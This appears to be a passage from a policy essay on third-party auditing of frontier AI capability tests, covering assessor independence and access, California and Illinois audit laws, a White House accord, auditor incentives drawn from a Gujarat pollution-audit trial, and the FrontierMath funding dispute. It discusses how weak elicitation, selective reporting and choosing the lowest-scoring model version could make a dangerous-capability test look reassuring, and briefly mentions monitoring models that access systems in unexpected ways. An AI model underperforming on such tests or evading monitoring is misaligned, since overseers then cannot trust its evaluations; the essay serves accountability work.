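| Several organisations with different expertise take part and can report disagreements | OpenAI has signed up four assessors; Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
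| Methods, findings, access and terms are public, apart from narrow redactions within a time limit | OpenAI's 2025 terms make the agreement itself confidential |
| Assessors have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | OpenAI's published excerpts contain none, though the full contracts might |
| Access matches that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | METR has begun to get this at Anthropic; the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model |

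The OpenAI terms predate the letter, and the company may have improved them since. Some later work has come closer to the Forum's conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. In the investigation at OpenAI a few months later, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, although the investigators explained how much the redactions mattered. METR's publication terms thus differed considerably within a single year, so readers have to check the terms of each report before relying on it.

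The Forum's independence condition also rules out significant other business with the developer. This could be a problem for Accenture, which earns its money by helping companies adopt AI. Whether it meets the condition depends on how much of that business involves Anthropic's products. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying Accenture for the evaluation, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

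Developers and assessors disagree most clearly about access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while the AI Evaluator Forum wants them to have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors. The developers' rule works well when everyone knows the question. If Quill only has to measure how often Tarn 4 can break into a test network, it doesn't need Tarn's internal messages. But an assessor who checks Tarn's testing can't ask for the two missing batches if she doesn't know they exist. The evaluators' rule is better for her. Charnock and colleagues suggest a workable version, in which the developer grants requests for relevant information by default and must give a specific reason for any refusal.

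### Whether the assessor will be invited back

The most serious objection to private assessors is that they need the developer's goodwill. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that the company will never invite him back, or hire him, unless his report is glowing. He adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These ties are common in a small field. For example, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations it examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

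Defenders of private assessment propose several safeguards, each of which solves part of the problem. Before work begins, the developer and assessor can agree on the assessor's rights, including access to particular systems, a way to request more, and a promise that the developer won't sue over good-faith testing. The developer then can't easily cut the assessor off halfway through because it dislikes the early results. But the agreement doesn't oblige the developer to hire the same assessor for its next model.

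If Quill has editorial control, Tarn can't rewrite its conclusions, but Quill can still soften them itself. Similarly, if Quill has to disclose redactions and say whether they affect its conclusions, readers will know when Tarn has removed something important, but not when Quill has chosen to leave out a criticism.

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would weaken even these protections by letting a developer block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. They acknowledge that the clause might encourage nervous companies to take part, but they also want guarantees that developers can't block publication. An exit clause would badly undermine certification, because every published certificate would be favourable and readers couldn't tell how many assessments had ended badly.

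There is some evidence that assessors don't lose access for honest criticism. METR published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and by October Anthropic was giving it much more access. But this is only one case, and it involves a company that wants a reputation for welcoming scrutiny. If an assessor toned down a report to keep a client, the public would see no sign of it.

Assessors also have some bargaining power, because few organisations can do this work. If Tarn dropped METR after a critical report, it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement, and people would notice. That advantage will shrink as large firms enter the field and give developers more assessors to choose from.

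A longer contract would address the problem more directly than better rules about drafts. Tarn could commit to the same assessor for its next three major models before anyone has tested the first, and agree to publish its reasons if it ends the contract early. Quill would still have to think about renewal, but not every time it wrote a report. Tarn would also need to give up any right to block publication. A private assessor with those terms and access like an employee's could credibly certify much of Tarn's testing, including the choice of tasks and the elicitation, which are the hardest parts to judge from outside. No developer is known to have offered all of these terms.

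## Accrediting assessors and requiring audits by law

Even if Tarn gave Quill a contract like that, readers would have to trust that Quill is competent, because anyone can set up a firm and call it an AI auditor. Older industries deal with this by having somebody check the assessors.

### The chain behind a certificate

An ordinary safety certificate, say for an electric kettle, depends on a chain of checks. Experts write a standard for kettles, and a certification body tests the kettle against it and signs the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the certification body does bad work.

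International standards govern the assessors in this chain. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, bars them from selling advice on the products they certify. It also requires someone who took no part in the evaluation to make the final decision. At Quill, the engineer who spent two weeks attacking a test network with Tarn 4 could not also sign the certificate. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, may suit capability testing better, because it lets inspectors use professional judgement to decide whether something meets a general requirement, such as "adequate" elicitation.

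US law requires listed companies to have outside auditors examine their accounts. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress put those auditors under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation whose rules need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial markets regulator. Audit firms must register with the PCAOB and follow its auditing standards. Its inspectors select finished audits and review the auditors' working papers, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

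Financial auditing relies on two sets of standards, one for how a company draws up its accounts and one for how an auditor examines them. Tarn's case would likewise need a standard for running capability tests and another for auditing them. The EU Code is a rough version of the testing standard, but the auditing standard hardly exists.

Four American schemes from the second half of 2026 supply parts of such a chain for AI.

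| Scheme | Must a developer hire an assessor? | What the assessor examines | Who vets the assessor | Sanction on a bad assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The risks of an AI system, by methods the assessor proposes | A state agency | Loss of the state's designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | Controls a company needs to comply with state law | Nobody in advance | Removal from a register |
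| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | The developer, under criteria in the law | None in the audit clause |
| White House accord | By voluntary pledge | "Model safety" | Nobody named | None known |

### California's designation and register

Both California laws date from 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application rules, selection criteria and procedures for removing an IVO. It sets no date for designating the first IVO.

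An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. This requirement may be the most useful part of the law for capability testing, because a public official would have to decide whether Quill's way of judging a test is sound. The agency must also consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether the companies it assesses have any control over it. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate but can't accept a fee that depends on the verdict.

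When deciding whether to suspend or remove an IVO, the agency must consider misstatements in audit reports, poor documentation, conflicts of interest, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. An auditor who approved a test with a far too small token budget could seemingly be removed on the last ground, but only if someone noticed the mistake. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to inspect their finished audits, as the PCAOB does for financial audits.

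Developers also don't have to hire an IVO. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version of the bill gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system that a designated private body had certified. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case.

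The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a state commission would have written a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The final law instead requires the agency to look for existing standards, with help from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

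AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, without registering. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so the rule would probably cover an audit of how Tarn carried out its promised tests. It probably wouldn't apply to a second opinion that only measures what Tarn 4 can do.

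Getting onto the register is easy. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor submits its contact details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of itself in up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, along with the basis for any claims about the procedure's accuracy. The law does not require the agency to check whether the procedure is sound, and the agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. The register is closer to a business directory than to accreditation. Even so, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

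The rules of conduct are stricter. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, so a firm that helped design Tarn's tests couldn't certify them. Anyone who had a significant role at the company in the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before working on that audit. But the ban on audit staff seeking or accepting a job with the company lasts only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months afterwards.

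The auditor's report must describe its own limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access. If Tarn withheld the helpful-only version of its model, and the gap mattered to the audit, Quill would have to say so in the report. But the law only requires Quill to give the report to Tarn, so the public might never see it.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the law's rules on independence and largely exempt from its rules on reports. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. This is a reasonable way to protect integrity, because accountants are already subject to a full system of standards, licences and sanctions. But none of those standards will help an accountant judge whether Tarn's prompts were good.

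### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI developers to have audits. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, also had an audit clause, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the enacted law has none. California's 2025 frontier AI law also lost its audit clause before enactment.

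SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies its audit requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are. Companies must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

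The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company can forbid her to take notes or make copies and can require her to work on its premises. She could still recompute the confidence limit on Tarn's 50 failures in Tarn's office, but reading thousands of pages of transcripts without taking notes would be very hard. It is also unclear whether "materials" includes the model, since the clause doesn't mention running it.

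In Illinois, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring such people. Illinois does not accredit auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

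The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section of the law. That section requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "internal controls". The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

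Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that officials have no explicit right to see the full report. That is a serious gap, because Tarn might redact the passage about its token budgets as a trade secret.

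The attorney general can sue a company that does not get an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Whether a compliance audit would catch a bad test

Developers don't have to undergo the Illinois audit until 2028, so nobody knows yet how auditors will interpret the law. Tarn's case suggests that their interpretation will depend mostly on what Tarn has promised.

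Suppose Tarn promises in its framework to test each new model for dangerous hacking abilities before release, "using appropriate elicitation". Tarn gives its model ten attempts at the simulated network, with 10 million tokens each, and records no successes. The auditor finds that the test took place before release, that the right committee saw the result, and that the model report describes it accurately. Tarn has kept its promise, even though AISI found that no model could finish such a network on a budget that small. The auditor could argue that the elicitation wasn't "appropriate", but only if she knew about AISI's finding and was willing to call the budget a material deviation.

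If the framework instead commits Tarn to raising the budget until the score stops rising, the auditor can see from the records that Tarn never tried a larger budget and report a clear breach. Tarn ran the same test in both cases, but a specific commitment gives the auditor something to enforce.

This rewards companies for vague promises. Most companies already promise little in their frameworks, as SaferAI's ratings showed. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does require each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. A company that said it followed the EU Code's rules on testing would give its auditor an outside standard to apply, but it could say something less definite.

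The law is stronger against selective reporting. If Tarn published its batch of 50 failures and left out the other two batches, it might not have broken its framework. But the statement that Tarn 4 failed all 50 attempts could be misleading, and the audit covers compliance with the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor could ask for a complete record of attempts. The law allows statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and that would be Tarn's defence.

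Whether an audit catches bad tests also depends heavily on how many tests the auditor examines. If Tarn ran 40 capability tests in a year and 4 were bad, an auditor who picked 5 at random would have a 43% chance of including at least one bad test. Picking 10 would raise the chance to 70%, though either way she would still have to recognise that the test was bad.

The audit may also come late. If Tarn releases a model in February and the auditor reports in December, customers will have used the model for ten months before anyone learns that the test was poor. Vietnam's AI law, by contrast, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm that sells advice on audits.

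A different legal duty would cover test quality better. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law requiring developers to hire independent evaluators to review their risk reports. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish a view on the report's analytical rigour, its redactions and its main claims about risk. Such an evaluator could say that Tarn had followed its policy perfectly but that its hacking test was still worthless. The rule would apply to Anthropic too, but Anthropic already pays for such reviews, so the proposal would cost it less than it would cost some competitors.

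### The White House accord

Some developers have promised to hire auditors much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI that the White House announced on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they met officials and set dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes their commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December.

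Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet its pledge by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving the report two years later.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the accord required accreditation, but the criticism still holds. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps use the assessors they already work with, while another signatory could hire a consultancy to review its paperwork.

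The companies have committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. They will presumably write these standards themselves. The White House describes the controls as monitoring the alignment of models in critical areas, so that they don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Capability tests are not the main subject of these controls, so an auditor could check them thoroughly without opening the records of Tarn's hacking test.

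The accord may still prove useful because six of the industry's largest companies will have to negotiate scope and access with an outside auditor a year before the Illinois duty begins. If they publish those terms, the legislators and agencies now writing rules will have a concrete example to copy or avoid.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to fill the gap in oversight of assessors. It would set audit standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope this would combine public authority with the speed of a private organisation. They also propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialist endorsements, so that Quill could qualify to judge hacking tests but not tests about biological viruses.

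Suppose Quill certifies the hacking test of Tarn 4, and a year later an inspector from the new body picks that audit for review. She reads Quill's working papers and finds that it accepted the 10-million-token budget without asking whether the score was still rising. Quill could lose its endorsement for hacking tests if she shows that it skipped a check a competent auditor would have made. She doesn't have to repeat the test or show that Tarn 4 is dangerous. A firm that expects such inspections has a reason to refuse to certify a weak test even when its client would prefer a quick approval.

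None of the four schemes in the table includes this kind of inspection. California's comes closest, because its agency can consider an IVO's competence when deciding whether to remove that IVO. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further by having a federal office license IVOs and receive their audit results.

If the government has to approve the standards, officials can block them or replace the people who wrote them, which is a problem from CAISI's recent history. Putting the body outside government departments, as the PCAOB model does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

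Some supporters of the proposal have a stake in it. Brundage works for AVERI, the auditing institute, and the co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions, all of which could win more work if audits became compulsory. Another co-author works for Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. The paper says that its co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

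### Missing standards and missing auditors

The main objection to accrediting assessors and requiring audits is that neither can work yet. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for such complex work. The Business Software Alliance (2025), another trade group, also opposed the bill. These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but their description was largely fair. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises such companies, expects a shortage of auditors in Illinois too. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

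The timetable makes this worse. Illinois will expect auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" from 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's register must open. No generally accepted standard exists for auditing a capability test. The first auditors will probably borrow from accounting standards, which cover how to draw a sample and document the work but not how hard Tarn should have tried to get the best out of its model.

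The California committee replied in its analysis that the trade groups had pointed out a lack of rules on who may audit and how, and that legislators could write them. That is a good argument for accreditation but a weaker one for requiring audits before the rules exist. A better argument for requiring audits early is that few firms will train auditors if no developer has to buy an audit.

The shortage of people also looks less severe if one firm doesn't have to do everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, and the Illinois competence clause seems to allow both. An accounting firm could handle the sampling, the interviews and the records, while a firm like Irregular judged the elicitation. Desai argues that the work needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals, and cites a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company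 with its own AI certification. The service combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. It shows that the two professions can work together, though it isn't designed for frontier developers' capability tests.

Standards may be harder to produce than auditors. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the proposed California commission, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. Capability testing changes too quickly for such a long process, so the accreditor will probably need standards it can revise every few months, with provisional rules where the science is unsettled.

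Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor who fears an inspection or a lawsuit will prefer to check things that nobody can dispute, such as whether a meeting took place. Developers also have reason to want narrow, cautiously worded audits. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and serve as evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege in the process.

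To prevent box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria where necessary, not just confirm that the company followed its own. They also want conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them stops being true, such as when the model changes. But an auditor with more freedom is harder to supervise. If Quill and a competitor use different criteria, readers can't compare their verdicts, and an inspector has no fixed rule for judging either of them.

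A sensible compromise would be for auditors to complete a checklist for what they can count and sign an opinion, with reasons, on the choice of tasks and the elicitation. Inspectors could then review the reasoning. Financial auditing already works this way for uncertain estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid. The PCAOB's inspectors check whether the auditor tested the assumptions behind an estimate, rather than whether it came true.

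## Who pays the assessor, and what that does to the verdict

An inspector who might read Quill's working papers gives Quill a reason to be strict. But Tarn pays Quill's fee and will soon choose an assessor for its next model, which gives Quill a reason to be lenient. Purely as business, a lenient verdict pays when

*F* > *q* × *L*

where *F* is the future income that leniency protects, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the verdict as wrong, and *L* is what the assessor loses if that happens.

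### Quill's incentives in numbers

Suppose Quill, an assessor, finds that its client Tarn used far too small a token budget in its hacking test. Quill could earn $3 million from Tarn over the next few years, and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping that work if it approves the test and a 40% chance if it objects. Approval therefore adds $1.5 million to its expected revenue from Tarn. Quill also thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will discover the approval was wrong, which would lose it $10 million of business from other clients, an expected loss of $500,000. On balance, Quill can expect to be $1 million better off if it approves the bad test.

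If a central fund pays Quill but Tarn still chooses its assessor, Quill's incentive stays the same, because it still wants Tarn to choose it next time. If an outside body assigns assessors by lottery, the verdict no longer affects who gets the next job. Quill might still hope to sell Tarn other security services, so we can assume that approval protects $300,000 for Quill. The outside body could also repeat 20% of all assessments without warning. If its checkers recognise a wrongful approval 80% of the time, the chance that one is exposed rises from 5% to about 20%.

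| Arrangement | Income that approval protects | Expected loss from exposure | Net gain from approving a bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn chooses and pays | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| A fund pays, Tarn chooses | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| A fund pays, a lottery chooses | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | −$0.2 million |
| Tarn chooses and pays, with re-checks | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | −$0.5 million |
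| A fund pays, a lottery chooses, with re-checks | $0.3 million | $2.0 million | −$1.7 million |

The $10 million is the least certain of these numbers, because it assumes that Quill's other clients want a strict assessor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a reputation for leniency helps an auditor get work when companies choose their own. If half of that business would stay with Quill after a scandal, re-checks alone threaten it with a loss of only about $1 million, and approving the bad test becomes profitable again. It remains unprofitable if re-checks are combined with a lottery.

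### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested this combination on pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an outside audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the readings were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

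The trial covered 473 plants and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half the plants under a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

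The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too. For dust in chimney gases, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% at between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

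Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one, so the new system didn't just attract more honest firms. Higher pay alone is also a poor explanation, because auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but actually taking the measurements cost them about 26,000 more.

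The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, mainly against plants far over the limit.

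The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference in pollution. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

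### Payment is only part of the explanation

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate, even at plants that still chose and paid for their own audits. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that auditors who fear being re-checked may behave better whoever pays them.

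Under the old system, auditors still reported 17% of readings as over the limit, so paying clients didn't always get the result they wanted. False reporting also continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants just under the dust limit and the colleges found only 14% there. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so at least some plants seem to have valued an honest report.

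Credit ratings follow the simple model more closely. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Duflo and colleagues describe research by Strobl and Xia, who compared this kind of agency with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger *F*. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, the business-oriented team that issued ratings and the team that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. For the same reason, the person at Quill who hopes to sell Tarn the next contract shouldn't decide the verdict.

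Financial auditing offers fewer lessons because reformers have mostly left its payment system alone. When Congress created the PCAOB, it let companies continue to choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found little evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and declined to recommend one.

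### From chimneys to models

The Gujarat colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment as the auditors. No comparable measurement exists for a model's ability to break into a company network. A checker can recount Tarn's attempts and recompute the scores, so a re-check would work well for that part of Quill's job. But if Quill judged that Tarn's prompts were good enough and the checker disagrees, no further measurement can settle who is right.

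Re-checking is a much weaker deterrent when most of the checkers' objections are matters of opinion. Suppose that, as a result, they recognise a wrongful approval only 25% of the time. The chance of exposure then falls from 20% to about 10%, and Quill's expected loss falls to about $1 million. If Tarn still chooses its assessor, Quill comes out about $500,000 ahead by approving the bad test. Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer therefore matters more when re-checks are less reliable.

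Paying for accuracy could even do harm. In Gujarat, an auditor earned the bonus by measuring properly, but an AI assessor could earn it by guessing which prompts and tools the checker would use and copying them. The assessor and the checker would then get the same score and miss the same ability. A bonus for matching the checker makes sense only for things people can count. For elicitation, it would be better to reward an assessor for getting stronger performance from the model than the developer or the checker did.

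A lottery also needs enough entrants. In the trial's second year, 34 audit firms took part, all doing the same job. AI assessors are few and specialised, so a lottery among them could assign SecureBio's biologists to judge a hacking test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an assessor at Tarn would. They also note that reputation matters more in a market with few firms, though American experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

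Finally, the trial had legal backing. Plants had to use the auditor they drew, and the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit, though about 30% submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that dislikes the result of a voluntary lottery can decline to take part.

### Fees, credits, donors and friends

Private assessors fund their work in quite different ways. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and refuses them from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was previously open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule doesn't seem to have left METR short of money. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* puts METR's funding commitments at about $71 million over six months in 2026.

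According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges clients a fair market fee, at least until the field has a better arrangement. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in that developer's evaluation. Charging has some merit, since charities would otherwise pay to check some very rich companies. But none of these rules addresses the incentive to please a client in the hope of another contract.

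AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage co-founded, relies on donors, some of whom have interests of their own. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists among them several current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, as well as the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the employees would love to see more accountability. They may well, but employees who own shares also gain when their company does well. METR turns down this kind of money. AVERI says in its defence that no donor provides most of its funding and that it is a think tank with no plans to audit on a large scale.

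Developers also give assessors free use of their models. METR uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, and five companies have offered AVERI credits. These gifts can be worth a lot, as the computing bill for investigating OpenAI's July incident showed. An assessor needs to run the model it is assessing, so it would be odd to charge it for that. Credits for an assessor's other research are harder to defend, because a developer could withdraw them after a critical report without breaking any agreement about the assessment.

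Past or prospective jobs at developers can also influence an assessor. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn writes that people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, and Barnes has said that developers' soaring pay constrains METR's recruiting. An engineer at Quill who hopes Tarn will hire her has a reason to be lenient, even if Quill arranges its fees carefully.

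Friendships are the hardest ties to regulate. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of work on AI risk and supports both AVERI and the research group Epoch AI. It requires staff who investigate grants to list possible conflicts and update the list every year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. A certifier could easily copy this rule, though in such a small field most experts may have something to declare.

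### An assessor that takes no fees

METR's experience suggests that an assessor's reliance on good relationships with companies may be a bigger problem than money. METR acknowledges in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on such relationships and that this affected the report. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

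METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice. But an assessor that didn't need the companies' goodwill might have looked for more evidence or published the claim with a caveat. METR deserves credit for telling readers about this, which few assessors do. One reader commented that the evaluator would lose more than the company if their relationship ended.

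Here, the assessor's incentive to be lenient is to keep its access to Tarn's next model, not to keep a fee. Replacing fees with donations or a central fund does nothing to reduce that incentive. A legal duty to let the assessor in, or a contract covering several models, would reduce it more.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute in January 2025 showed how much a developer can gain by paying for an assessment, even without influencing the verdict. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on it. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that the public learned only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

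A writer on the forum LessWrong complained, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see all of them, along with the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying.

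An Epoch employee replied on LessWrong that the secrecy had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. But a company can gain from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Other developers didn't have that opportunity, so comparisons with their models were suspect too. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to seek a low score instead. Tarn could pick the version that scored lowest on Quill's hacking tasks and present it as the safest, when it had only become worse at those tasks. Whoever pays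 for a test should therefore not own the questions or see the answers.

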